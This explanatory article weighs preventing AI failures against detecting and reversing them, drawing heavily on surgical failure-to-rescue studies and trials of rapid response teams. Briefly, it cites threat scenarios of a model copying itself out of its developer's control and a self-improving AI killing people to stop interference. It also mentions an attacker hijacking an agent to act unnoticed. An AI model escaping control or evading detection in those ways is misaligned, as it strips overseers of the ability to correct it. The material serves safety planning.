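# Rescue capacity versus error rate as the target of AI safety engineering

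## Two ways to reduce the harm that failures do

AI safety engineering is the work of preventing AI systems from causing harm through mistakes, misuse or unintended goals. Most of its methods are meant to make failures rarer, such as training models to behave well, testing them before release and holding back the ones that do badly. Other methods are designed for the failures that happen anyway, and are meant to catch and correct them before the damage becomes permanent. Hospitals, airlines and internet companies have used both approaches for decades, so their records are useful evidence on how AI developers should divide their effort. The comparison began in surgery, where researchers noticed that hospitals with similar complication rates could have very different death rates.

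An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to carry out tasks. Suppose a small company lets one tidy its shared folders, and it occasionally deletes the wrong file. The company could try to make this happen less often by using a better model, writing clearer instructions or requiring a person to approve each deletion. Or it could keep backups, watch for odd deletions and restore any files the agent deleted by mistake.

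The *error rate*, p, is the share of operations, model releases or agent tasks in which something goes wrong. In this example, it is the share of tidying tasks in which the agent deletes a file it should have kept. *Rescue* means detecting a failure and stopping or reversing it before it does its full harm. *Failure to rescue*, q, is the share of failures that end in the full harm, and an organisation's *rescue capacity* is the share that it rescues, 1 − q. If p is 2% and q is 20%, the agent deletes the wrong file in 20 out of 1,000 tasks. The company recovers the file in 16 of those cases and loses it permanently in the other 4.

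Economists have older names for these two approaches. *Prevention and Precaution*, a survey of the economic literature by Courbage, Peter and colleagues, calls spending that lowers the probability of a loss "self-protection" and spending that lowers its severity "self-insurance". It counts both as "prevention", a word that writers on AI policy usually reserve for measures that make failures less likely.

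### Detection, containment and reversal

Rescue consists of detection, containment and reversal. A failure is detected when someone able to act learns of it, so an unread log entry doesn't count. The detection delay is the time from the start of the failure to that moment. Containment stops the failure from spreading. If an agent is deleting files, for example, an administrator can suspend its access and halt the nightly job that would copy the deletions into the backup. Reversal undoes the damage. In software, this is usually done by rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state.

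Computer security has a similar division. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, finalised guidance on incident response intended to reduce both the number of incidents and their impact. NIST's life cycle for a single incident consists of Detect, Respond and Recover. Preparation is a broader, continuing activity outside that cycle.

A rescue succeeds only if all three of its parts work. If each part works 93% of the time, independently of the others, the rescue succeeds about 80% of the time, which is the rate for the company in the example. If the company had perfect alarms but no backups, it would still lose every deleted file.

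*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of AI systems that make sequences of clinical decisions, measured the gap between noticing an error and fixing it. The study took 150 occasions on which a system made its first error and varied the feedback that followed. The system had resolved the error by the next checkpoint in 24.8% of cases after a bare rejection, and in 72.6% after feedback with clinical content in ordinary prose. Repairing the original error did not make the later decisions safe, apparently because the systems kept applying the framing of the correction after the clinical evidence had changed.

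Reversing a change to even one file is harder than it looks. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist. Whoever restores it must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. No outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose an agent garbles a file and a colleague adds a page before anyone notices. Restoring the saved copy wipes out the colleague's page. Waghmare and Sufi tested this in 48 small trials with text files. Whenever someone had written to the file after the agent, restoring the saved copy brought back the original contents but destroyed the later work. A merge procedure did better when the agent's and the colleague's edits were in separate paragraphs, but it left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped. The trials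 used local files under controlled conditions, so they show that the problem exists but not how often it would arise in an office.

Some changes happen outside the system. If the agent emails the file to a customer or pays an invoice it found in the folder, restoring the folder doesn't reverse the email or the payment. The company can at best compensate for these external effects, with a refund or an apology. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore recommends that designers describe undo by its consequences and not only by the command, since reverting a local file doesn't retract a release. Its rule for dividing effort between prevention and rescue is that the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand.

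### The expected harm of a task

Let L be the loss if rescue fails, and let c be the cost that remains if it succeeds: the hour someone spends finding the backup, the work that had to wait. The expected harm per task is then

H = p[qL + (1 − q)c]

The term in brackets is the average harm from one failure, and p is how often a failure happens. If L is 100 and c is 5, in any unit the company chooses, and p is 2% and q is 20% as before, the average harm is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 5 = 24, so H is 0.48. Halving p lowers H to 0.24. Halving q instead lowers the average harm to 14.5 and H to 0.29.

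Prevention reduces harm more in that comparison, and this doesn't depend on the particular numbers. The formula can be rewritten as H = p[c + q(L − c)]. Cutting p shrinks the whole expression, while cutting q shrinks only the q(L − c) term and leaves c, the cost of a failure even when rescue is perfect. If the company cuts either one by a fraction r, cutting p reduces H by r × p × c more. Here that is 0.05, the gap between 0.29 and 0.24. Since c can't be negative, prevention is never worse for equal proportional cuts, and the two are equal only when rescue leaves no cost. To match a halving of p, the company would have to cut q by 63%, from 20% to about 7.4%. Perfect rescue would still leave H at 0.1.

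The comparison means little unless the cuts are proportional. Lowering p by one percentage point saves 0.24 and lowering q by one point saves 0.019, but p can fall by only two points. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) also compare proportional cuts in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. They write the probability that a risk causes human extinction as the product of three probabilities: that prevention fails, that the response then fails to keep the catastrophe from becoming global, and that humanity's resilience then fails as well. Halving any factor halves the product, so they compare how often one can halve each. Their formula has no counterpart of c, so the same proportional cut to any layer has the same effect, whereas in the harm formula a cut to p reduces harm slightly more than the same proportional cut to q.

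If equal cuts favour prevention, a case for putting rescue first has to rest on something else, most obviously cost. The first halving of an error rate may take a week's work on the agent's instructions and the fifth may take a new model, while a backup costs about the same throughout. Once the cheap prevention is done, a 63% cut in q can easily cost less than another halving of p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect diminishing returns in every layer, and conclude that anyone with a large enough budget should fund all of them. They make an exception for a layer that almost never works and that money can hardly improve. For example, people could try to deflect a large asteroid or secure food production in advance, but they could do little between the impact and the global catastrophe.

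Rescue can also cover causes that nobody foresaw. A preventive measure tends to address one cause, such as an ambiguous instruction, a software bug or a malicious text that the agent reads and obeys, whereas a backup protects files whatever the cause. Suppose the 2% error rate comes from ten causes of equal size. Eliminating one saves 0.048 per task, while halving q with a better backup saves 0.19, almost as much as eliminating four causes. But someone still has to foresee that files might disappear, and a backup of them can't undo an unexpected payment.

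The remaining argument for rescue is that a failure someone catches and examines can lead to a fix, which lowers p later on. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose structured, blameless reviews of single cases for clinical AI, modelled on the conferences at which doctors discuss deaths and complications. They argue that monitoring a model in aggregate can reveal that its performance has changed, but doesn't explain how a risk arose between the system, the clinicians and the workflow around them. If such reviews cut p from 2% to 1.6% and q were also halved, H would be 0.23, slightly below what halving p achieves alone. Whether reviews achieve that much would have to be measured, and Mui and colleagues propose a framework but don't report a trial of it. Developers also learn from testing before release, so learning favours rescue only where real use exposes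 failures that tests miss.

The effect can run the other way. A company that trusts its backups may let the agent work in more folders with less checking. In the example, a rise in p from 2% to 3.3% would cancel the whole benefit of halving q. Neither the analysis by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues nor the harm formula includes such interactions between layers.

Surveillance bias can also distort the measured values of p and q. A company that starts looking harder will find wrong deletions that it used to miss, most of them harmless. Its measured error rate then goes up and its measured failure to rescue goes down, though neither the agent nor the backups have changed. The bias has less effect on the number of files lost for good per thousand tasks, because people tend to notice eventually that a file they need is gone.

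### Rescue as a race

The formula treats q as a number that the company can set. In practice q depends heavily on time. Suppose that a response arrives at a constant rate μ and irreversible harm at a constant rate λ, independently of each other. (A constant rate means that the chance of arrival in the next minute is the same however long the wait has been.) The chance that the response arrives first is then

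μ/(μ + λ)

which is a standard property of such waiting times, set out for example in lecture notes from Columbia University. The mean wait is one divided by the rate, so a mean response time of 2 hours makes μ 0.5 per hour. If irreversible harm takes 10 hours on average, λ is 0.1 and the chance of rescue is 0.5/0.6, or 83%. If irreversible harm takes 6 minutes on average, λ is 10 and the chance is 0.5/10.5, or 5%.

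In the example, the ten hours might be the time until the nightly job overwrites the only backup, and the six minutes might be the time until a customer opens an email the agent should never have sent. The company is equally alert in both cases. Putting these chances into the harm formula, with p, L and c as before, gives the following.

| | 10 hours to irreversible harm | 6 minutes to irreversible harm |
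|---|---|---|
| Chance of rescue | 83% | 5% |
| Expected harm per task | 0.42 | 1.91 |
| Expected harm with the mean response time cut to 1 hour | 0.27 | 1.83 |
| Expected harm with the error rate halved | 0.21 | 0.95 |

Responding twice as fast removes about a third of the harm when the damage is slow, and about 4% when it is fast. To get back to an 83% chance of stopping the damage in time when it takes six minutes, the company would need a mean response time of 72 seconds. A person who checks messages between meetings won't respond that quickly, so in practice the company would need automatic detection and shut-off.

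Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so doubling the time to irreversible harm helps as much as halving the response time, and is often easier. If deleted files stay in a bin for thirty days, even a slow and inattentive company has a good chance of recovering them. Holding outgoing emails for an hour similarly gives the company a chance to stop them.

People who guard nuclear sites have long reasoned this way. The International Training Course's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a teaching text, calls this the principle of timely detection. Each intruder path has a critical detection point, the last sensor that leaves the guards enough time to arrive before the intruder finishes. Only detection up to that point counts towards the chance of interrupting the intruder, so an accurate alarm further along may still be useless. The course then multiplies the chance of interruption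 by the chance that guards who arrive in time overcome the intruder.

The course's simplest calculation uses fixed times, whereas the constant-rate race model uses random ones. If the company always responded 2 hours after the failure began, rescue would be certain when irreversible harm always took 10 hours and impossible when it always took 6 minutes. Where times vary little, the race model therefore underestimates the chance of rescue from slow failures and overestimates it for fast ones. It also treats detection, containment and reversal as a single wait, although not all of them have to finish before the harm would become irreversible. For example, once the administrator has suspended the agent and protected the backup, restoring the file can wait until Monday.

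Another difference is whether someone causes the failure deliberately. The course rates a facility by its weakest path because an intruder chooses where to go in. An agent that deletes files by accident isn't looking for a weak point, but an attacker who has taken control of the agent will look for an action that nobody notices in time. The company's usual rescue rate is therefore a poor guide to how it would fare against an attack.

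### Positions on which should come first

AI companies' published policies lean towards prevention. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found capability thresholds in each policy it studied, such as the point at which a model could help someone develop biological weapons. The companies commit to testing whether a model is approaching a threshold. If it is, they commit to protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and adding safeguards on its use.

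Mengesha (2026), in *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, argues that this emphasis leaves a gap. The policies have clear internal triggers and firm commitments to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards, but much less on what happens among companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments if something goes wrong anyway. Mengesha's scenarios include a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself further, so that nobody can tell how dangerous the situation is, and a cyberattack that spreads into the safety procedures of biological laboratories. In such a crisis, the people who have to act together would be having the crucial conversations for the first time.

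This is a claim about where additional effort does the most good. Mengesha grants that prevention is still the main consideration for existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and expects it to mostly succeed. But even prevention that works 99% of the time lets some failures through, and a society with no capacity to respond has to rely more and more on prevention.

Mengesha argues that people neglect preparedness because it is a public good. Everyone benefits, but the burden falls on whoever slows down, narrows a release or pays for standby capacity. Companies also like to keep their options open, and a published trigger removes some of them. A trigger loses credibility if it goes off too easily and lets harm build up if it is set too high. Uncertainty about what others will do adds to the problem. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute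 jointly to avert a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold for disaster lay, even among players who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes.

As a remedy, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios. Companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file response plans in advance, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would use. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Those who filed might post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Mengesha takes the model from other fields with catastrophic risks. International health rules require countries to report outbreaks within set times, and nuclear regulators share a standard scale for classifying accidents.

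The diagnosis fits what METR found in the policies. The remedy has less support, because Mengesha argues from analogy and doesn't estimate how much harm a coordinated response would avert. Mengesha acknowledges that the analogies are imperfect, because nuclear and health authorities built up trust over decades and learned from accidents, and AI may allow neither. Mengesha also warns that the registry could fail if organisations file plans they can't or won't carry out, or if everyone mistakes a filed plan for readiness.

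Others go further and treat failure as a normal condition that institutions must be able to absorb. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests that the most consequential failure may be that society gradually loses its ability to detect, contest and correct errors, which could make institutions fragile even when error rates are modest. On this view, a safety review should assess whether an AI system strengthens or weakens the error correction around it. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) applies similar reasoning to measurement. It distinguishes an agent's accuracy in isolation from the reliability of the people and machines that work with it, and argues that an imperfect AI checker can still make a workplace safer by interrupting a chain of human errors. In the harm formula, a test score estimates p, but H also depends on q.

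Supporters of this view can argue that recovery has received little attention. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) observed that AI safety concentrated on robustness and safety by design and did not explicitly optimise for resilience. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. This neglect makes it more likely that easy improvements remain, though it doesn't prove that they do.

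The opposing view is that the worst failures allow no recovery, so prevention is the only thing worth much effort against them. High stakes alone don't establish this, because as L grows in the harm formula, c becomes negligible beside it and halving q saves almost as much as halving p. Prevention is favoured when q is close to 100% and can't be lowered, as when the harm is complete within minutes and the response takes hours.

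Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss one such case for AI, a system that rapidly and unexpectedly improves itself and then kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives. They class its origin as unseen because no known machine-learning method behaves this way, so it would also be hard to prevent. The damage would grow in one leap or in a very fast cascade, leaving few chances to intervene. They note that whether a cascade is too fast to stop depends partly on the responders, since better technology and institutions can shorten response times.

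## Surgical deaths: hospitals with similar complication rates and different death rates

Researchers have known since the 1970s that some American hospitals lose far more surgical patients than others. This could be because more of their patients have complications, or because more of the patients with complications die. Silber, Williams and colleagues measured the two separately in *Hospital and patient characteristics associated with death after surgery* (1992), which introduced the term "failure to rescue" for deaths after a complication. They studied 5,972 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, who had a planned gallbladder removal or a common prostate operation. They calculated the share of patients who died, the share who had a complication, and the share of those with a complication who died. If every death follows a complication, the first figure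 is the product of the other two, just as the harm formula multiplies p by q.

The complication rate depended mainly on the patients, while failure to rescue depended more on the hospital and less on how ill patients were when they arrived. A frail patient is more likely to get pneumonia in any hospital, but whether a nurse notices it on the first night and a doctor comes depends on the hospital. The National Quality Forum, a US body that endorses measures of hospital quality, also argues that errors in adjusting for severity of illness distort failure-to-rescue rates less than plain death rates, because everyone in the calculation already has a complication.

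In 1997 the same group used the records of 74,647 general surgery patients to rank 142 hospitals by their rates of death, complications and failure to rescue, adjusting for how ill the patients were. The ranking by deaths had a correlation of only 0.208 with the ranking by complications, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Its correlation with the ranking by failure to rescue was 0.90, partly because the same deaths count in both rates. Still, a hospital's complication rate was a poor guide to a patient's chance of dying there, and the group advised against judging hospitals on complications alone.

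### The best and worst hospitals

Two studies from 2009 made the finding well known. In *Variation in hospital mortality associated with inpatient surgery*, Ghaferi, Birkmeyer and Dimick (2009) used a clinical registry covering 84,730 patients who had general or vascular surgery between 2005 and 2007. They ranked the hospitals by risk-adjusted death rate, divided them into five groups and compared complications across the groups. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, the registry covered more than 150 hospitals, and those with high and low death rates performed a similar mix of operations.

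The same three researchers applied this method to Medicare patients in *Complications, Failure to Rescue, and Mortality With Major Inpatient Surgery* (2009). The study covered everyone who, in 2005 and 2006, had one of six major operations, including coronary bypass, heart valve replacement and removal of the pancreas.

| | Fifth of hospitals with lowest mortality | Fifth with highest mortality |
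|---|---|---|
| Registry: deaths | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| Registry: any complication | 26.9% | 24.6% |
| Registry: major complication | 16.2% | 18.2% |
| Registry: death after a major complication | 12.5% | 21.4% |
| Medicare: deaths | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| Medicare: any complication | 32.7% | 36.4% |
| Medicare: failure to rescue | 6.8% | 16.7% |

In the registry, the group of hospitals with the highest death rates recorded slightly fewer complications than the group with the lowest, but slightly more major ones. No single complication was significantly more common in one group than in another. But a patient with a major complication was almost twice as likely to die in the highest-mortality group as in the lowest, and the gap was even wider in the Medicare data.

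The worst Medicare hospitals had 1.11 times the complication rate of the best and 2.46 times the failure-to-rescue rate, which together gave them 2.73 times as many deaths after a complication. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into a sum, 0.11 + 0.90 = 1.01, in which rescue accounts for 89%. The same calculation for major complications in the registry gives rescue 82%. If the worst Medicare hospitals had matched the best on complications alone, deaths after a complication would have fallen from 6.1% of patients to 5.5%. Matching them on rescue alone would have lowered the figure to 2.5%.

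However, 8.0% of patients died in the worst hospitals, more than the calculated 6.1%. The calculation leaves out deaths with no recorded complication, which seem to make up about a quarter of deaths in both the worst and the best hospitals.

The surgeon and writer Atul Gawande brought the finding to a wider public in *Failure to Rescue*, his 2012 address at Williams College. He had expected the best hospitals to be better at preventing things from going wrong. Instead, he told the graduates, "They didn't fail less. They rescued more." (In the Medicare data they did fail slightly less.)

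His example was an 87-year-old woman who developed stomach pain shortly after an operation on an artery in her neck. A junior doctor had a vague suspicion that something was wrong. Her surgeon thought this alarmist but agreed to a scan, which showed that her stomach had twisted and become trapped in her chest, a condition with a textbook fatality rate of 80%. She was on an operating table within two hours and went home within a week. Nobody had foreseen the complication, and her surgeon had never seen one like it after neck surgery, but she survived because the surgeon acted on the junior doctor's suspicion.

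### Changes over time

Fry and colleagues (2019) examined whether rescue also explains changes in surgical deaths over time. According to a summary by NIHR, the British government's funder of health research, they followed 702,268 Medicare patients who had major surgery in 3,404 hospitals between 2005 and 2014. Deaths within 30 days fell from 7.7% to 6.5%. Failure to rescue fell from 22.9% to 20.3%, while serious complications changed little, from 14.8% to 14.4%. Mortality improved by very different amounts across hospitals. Failure to rescue explained 64% of that variation, complications explained 4–7%, and about 30% remained unexplained.

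The hospitals that improved most cut their death rate from 9.0% to 5.7%, while in the group that did worst it rose from 6.9% to 7.7%. But the first group started above the national average and the second below it, as one would expect if some of the change were regression to the mean. An average hospital contributed only about 206 patients over the ten years, so two or three deaths could move it from one group to another.

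The national averages don't depend on how hospitals are sorted, so they are better evidence that rescue improved. NIHR notes that hospitals may have spotted deteriorating patients earlier or treated them better, but that the study can't show which. The two rates also don't account for most of the deaths, since 22.9% of 14.8% is only 3.4%. Either most patients who died had no recorded serious complication, or the two rates use different lists of complications.

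Australian figures from roughly the same period show no lasting improvement. Ou, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Trends and Variations in the Rates of Hospital Complications*, analysed 4.36 million planned surgical admissions to 82 public hospitals in New South Wales. Failure to rescue rose from 12.8% in 2002 to 15.3% in 2006, then fell back to 12.8% by 2009. Complications and deaths within 30 days stayed roughly level after adjustment for changes in the patients. Ou and colleagues link the fall after 2006 to patient-safety agencies set up around then. They may be right, but a return to the 2002 rate is weak evidence for this, especially as nobody has explained the earlier rise.

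### Luck in the rankings

The size of the 2009 studies makes a weakness in their method easy to miss. Ghaferi and colleagues sorted hospitals by death rate and then looked for what else differed, which picks out unlucky hospitals along with bad ones. Deaths are much rarer than complications, so luck affects death rates more, and an unlucky hospital will tend to have an ordinary complication rate and a high failure-to-rescue rate.

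Suppose that all hospitals were equally good, with the same true p and the same true q, and differed only by chance. Ranking them by deaths would still produce a best and a worst group. One extra complication brings only q extra deaths on average, so most of the chance variation in deaths comes from which patients with complications happen to die. The share of the gap that falls to complications, measured in logarithms, is then roughly

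q(1 − p)/(1 − pq)

With p at 35% and q at 11%, both near the middle of the Medicare figures, complications would account for 7% of the variation in death rates and rescue for 93%, even if no hospital were better at rescue than another. In Ghaferi and colleagues' data, rescue accounted for 89%. The split alone therefore can't show that rescue is what separates good hospitals from bad ones.

Chance could also produce a sizeable gap in death rates between hospitals. The registry averaged at most about 565 patients per hospital. If every hospital had that many patients and a true death rate of 5%, an uncorrected ranking would still show death rates of about 6.3% in the worst fifth of hospitals and 3.7% in the best fifth. The reported rates were 6.9% and 3.5%. Statisticians can correct for this by pulling the estimates for small hospitals towards the average, and studies that do so provide the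 best evidence for real differences in rescue.

*Between-Hospital Variation in Failure to Rescue After Major Surgery* (Schwappach, Zwahlen and Havranek, 2026) uses national Swiss data from 2019 to 2023 to count deaths among patients who had any of five serious complications, such as pneumonia or sepsis. In the 61 hospitals with at least 100 such patients, 18% died. A model that allowed the hospitals to differ fitted the data far better than one that didn't, so the differences weren't only luck. The odds of death, adjusted for age, illness and type of operation, were 3.1 times as high in the worst hospital as in the best. A patient with an average risk of 18% would have roughly an 11% chance of dying in the best hospital and a 28% chance in the worst.

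### What hospitals notice and record

Complication rates also differ more between hospitals than the 2009 studies suggest. *Variation in postoperative complication rates after high-risk surgery in the United States*, which used data from 1996 and 1997 on three dangerous operations, found that complication rates varied nearly twofold between hospitals that performed different numbers of operations. Among the larger non-teaching hospitals in New South Wales, the best fifth had 8.1 complications per 1,000 admissions and the worst fifth had 31.1. Ou and colleagues ranked hospitals separately on each measure, so the hospitals with the most complications may not have been those with the most deaths. Their result is compatible with Ghaferi and colleagues', but it raises the question of why large differences in complications might not show up in deaths.

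Surveillance bias can make a hospital that watches closely for complications look worse at prevention and better at rescue than it is. Schwappach and colleagues cite a US study consistent with this, in which hospitals that reported better compliance with safety practices detected more complications and had lower rates of failure to rescue.

The bias can make prevention look like rescue. Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 patients. At the first, 300 have a complication and 60 of them die. The second prevents a third of these complications, so 200 patients have one and 40 die. In both hospitals 20% of patients with a complication die, so neither is better at rescue. But the second hospital also runs more scans and records minor complications in another 100 patients, which the first would have missed. Both hospitals therefore report a complication rate of 30%, but failure to rescue is 20%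 at the first and 13% at the second. A researcher who saw only these figures would attribute the entire difference in deaths to rescue, although it was all due to prevention.

A Swiss study of stomach cancer surgery may be a partial example of this. *Association between surgical volumes and postoperative outcomes after gastric cancer resection* (Klein, Warschkow and colleagues, 2026) compared hospitals by how many of these operations they performed. The busiest hospitals recorded complications in 53.8% of patients, and 1.4% of patients died. In hospitals with five or fewer operations a year, the figures were 43.4% and 2.8%. Fluid around the lungs and partly collapsed lungs, which a scan can reveal in a patient who feels well, were more common in busier hospitals. Wound infections and abdominal abscesses were less common there, which suggests some successful prevention. But respiratory failure,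 which staff could hardly overlook, was also more common in busier hospitals, and the busiest had the sickest patients. Better rescue probably explains some of the difference in deaths, but the study doesn't show how much, and the busiest group had only 11 deaths.

In Africa the worry is that hospitals record too little. *The African Surgical Outcomes Study* (Biccard, Madiba and colleagues) collected data on 11,422 adults who had inpatient surgery during a single week in 2016, in 247 hospitals across 25 countries. It copied the design of an earlier international survey to allow a comparison of planned operations. The African patients were about eleven years younger on average and had fewer complications (12.1% against 16.8%), but more of them died (1.1% against 0.5%). Among patients with a complication, 5.6% died in the African hospitals and 2.8% in the international survey.

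Biccard and colleagues attribute much of this to a shortage of staff and equipment for detecting and treating deterioration. The hospitals had a median of 0.7 specialist surgeons, obstetricians and anaesthetists per 100,000 people, while researchers think 20 to 40 are needed to reduce deaths. For planned and urgent operations combined, 94% of deaths came after the day of surgery, which left time when staff might have intervened.

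However, the low complication rate is doubtful. Only 26 of the 42 patients who died after planned surgery in the African sample had a recorded complication, while all 207 who died in the international survey did. The other 16 presumably had complications too. Hospitals that miss complications in patients who die probably miss many more in patients who recover. Biccard and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of diagnostic tests may have led to under-reporting.

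Other surveys also suggest that poorer countries don't really have fewer complications. *Surgical outcomes research in LMICs* (Jaraczewski, Diehl and colleagues, 2025) reviews six international surveys. One looked specifically for wound infections after bowel and stomach surgery, and found them in 9.4% of patients in the most developed countries and 23.2% in the least developed. Another, of cancer surgery, found similar rates of major complications in rich and poor countries, but up to five times as many deaths in poor countries among the patients who had them.

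The difference in rescue is more robust. If the true complication rate in the African sample was 16.8%, the same as in the international survey, the 42 deaths would mean a failure-to-rescue rate of at most 6.5%, still more than twice the international figure. The rescue rates would be equal only if about 39% of the African patients had complications, more than three times the recorded share. Under-reporting on that scale seems unlikely. The African patients had different operations and diseases, but they were also younger and in better general health, which makes their higher death rate harder to attribute to differences between the patients.

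### Definitions and designs

Researchers don't agree on which complications to count. Varrella, Benzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-to-rescue in surgical practice*, cite a review that found 131 different complications in the definitions used by 295 studies. A study that includes minor complications will report a lower failure-to-rescue rate, because few patients die of them. Even for a single disease, the review *Failure to Rescue After Surgery for Pancreatic Cancer* reports pooled rates of 7.4%, 10.3% or 13.2%, depending on which complications are included and how long after the operation deaths are counted.

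This makes it unwise to compare rates from different studies, such as the 12.5% in the US registry and the 6.8% in Medicare. Within a study, the definition is the same for every hospital, though hospitals may apply it differently. A check of Swiss records confirmed 82 of 100 cases flagged in the national data as serious complications after surgery. In most of the false alarms, the patient already had the problem on admission. A hospital that takes in many very sick patients could therefore look bad at rescuing people from complications that its surgery didn't cause.

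Varrella and colleagues reviewed 38 recent clinical studies, all of them retrospective, meaning that the researchers used existing records. Such studies can find that hospitals with more nurses or larger intensive care units lose fewer patients after a complication. But those hospitals may also have more money, better surgeons or healthier patients, and statistical adjustment can't remove all the effects of these differences. Varrella and colleagues call for prospective studies that try to change rescue and measure the result.

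### Telling hospitals apart and saving patients

In the Swiss study, only 3.4% of the variation in whether patients with a complication died lay between hospitals, despite the threefold difference in odds. The rest came from differences between patients and from factors the model didn't capture. The odds of dying were six times as high for patients over 85 as for those under 45, and almost six times as high for patients with shock or cardiac arrest as for those with a blood clot. Because these differences are so large, the choice of hospital predicts little about who will survive, even though it can change an individual's chances considerably.

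Schwappach and colleagues estimate that 1,045 of the 7,114 deaths, about 15%, were due to hospitals performing worse than the national average. Two hospitals accounted for 39% of these excess deaths. The estimate attributes to hospital performance any variation in deaths that the model couldn't explain by the patients' condition, but they warn that some of this variation may come from differences in record-keeping and in the patients themselves. Only 32 of the 61 hospitals kept the same rating, as better, worse or as expected, in all three of the study's statistical models.

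The other 85% of the deaths are a reminder that comparing hospitals can't reveal the effect of a technique none of them uses yet. Suppose that every hospital in a country uses the same surgical technique and has a complication rate of 30%, while failure to rescue ranges from 10% to 20% and averages 15%. Differences in rescue then explain all of the variation in death rates. If every hospital learned to rescue as well as the best, deaths would fall by a third. But a new technique that cut complications to 15% everywhere would halve deaths.

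Gawande praised rescue, but in the same address he credited the great fall in surgical deaths to specialisation, planning and technology that stopped things from going wrong. Prevention has also made substantial progress more recently. *Trends in Adverse Event Rates in Hospitalized Patients, 2010-2019* (2022) used medical records from 3,156 US hospitals and found that harmful events during stays for major surgery fell from 204 to 130 per 1,000 discharges. These events included infections, falls and reactions to drugs, so they covered more than surgical complications. Hospitals could therefore still prevent more harm, even though Fry and colleagues found that complications barely changed over an overlapping period.

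A gap in rescue rates between hospitals suggests that better results are possible with existing medicine, because some hospitals already achieve them with similar patients. The others still have to find out what the best hospitals do differently and whether they can copy it. Copying it may only require moving a few nurses to the night shift, or it may take years of building up intensive care and getting junior doctors to speak up. After their survey, the African researchers tested closer monitoring after surgery in a randomised trial, and it didn't reduce deaths.

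## Hospital trials that tried to improve rescue

An experiment can show what would happen if a hospital deliberately improved its rescue. Comparing existing hospitals can't, because they differ in so many other ways. Since the early 2000s, researchers have randomly assigned hospitals or wards to add rescue capacity or carry on as before, then compared deaths. They usually count deaths among all patients, not only those with a recorded complication, so surveillance bias has little effect on the result.

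Most of the trials tested some form of rapid response system. These systems depend on patients deteriorating gradually, as they usually do. In *Rapid response systems*, Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon (2015) note that patients often show warning signs for several hours before their heart stops, with a median of six. A review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality divides the system into two halves. Ward staff notice the signs and call for help, then a team with intensive-care skills comes to the bedside, treats the patient and decides whether intensive care is necessary. Several trials tested little beyond improvements in noticing, which a hospital can make without getting better at treating patients.

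### Medical emergency teams

*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports the best-known trial, MERIT, which randomised 23 Australian hospitals. Twelve set up a medical emergency team, and eleven kept their existing cardiac arrest teams. The twelve spent four months teaching staff when to call the new team. The criteria included a pulse below 40 or above 140, a systolic blood pressure below 90, a marked drop in consciousness, and serious worry about a patient for any other reason. The investigators then counted cardiac arrests, unplanned admissions to intensive care and unexpected deaths for six months.

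| Per 1,000 admissions | Without the new team | With the new team | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to an emergency team | 3.1 | 8.7 | 0.0001 |
| Any of the three outcomes | 5.86 | 5.31 | 0.640 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 | 0.736 |
| Unplanned intensive care | 4.68 | 4.19 | 0.599 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 | 0.752 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the team had no effect. Staff called for help almost three times as often, but chance could easily explain the differences in outcomes.

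Staff also often failed to call the team when they should have. Among patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team beforehand for only 30%. That was still more than in the control hospitals, where staff made a call before about 9% of unplanned admissions to intensive care. The 30% excludes patients who met the criteria but died or recovered on the ward, so the share among all patients who met the criteria could be higher or lower.

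Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult*, thought the most likely explanation for the null result was that the trial was too small. The investigators had calculated that 18 hospitals would be enough to detect a 30% fall in the combined outcome. But bad outcomes were rarer and varied more between hospitals than they had expected, and they later estimated that they would have needed more than 100 hospitals.

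Staff often failed to call the team, so a large effect was unlikely anyway. Suppose that a timely call halves a patient's risk of death, and that staff call for 30% of the patients at risk in hospitals with the team and 9% in the others. Deaths would then be only 11% lower with the team. The investigators planned for an effect about three times as large, and detecting the smaller one would take roughly nine times as many hospitals.

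The table shows 10% fewer unexpected deaths, but this may be due to chance. Cochrane's *Checklists and specialist teams to recognise and manage sick people in hospital*, a 2021 evidence review, gives an adjusted odds ratio of 0.98 for the combined outcome, where 1 means no effect. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.83 to 1.16. This seems to rule out a 30% reduction but not a 10% one.

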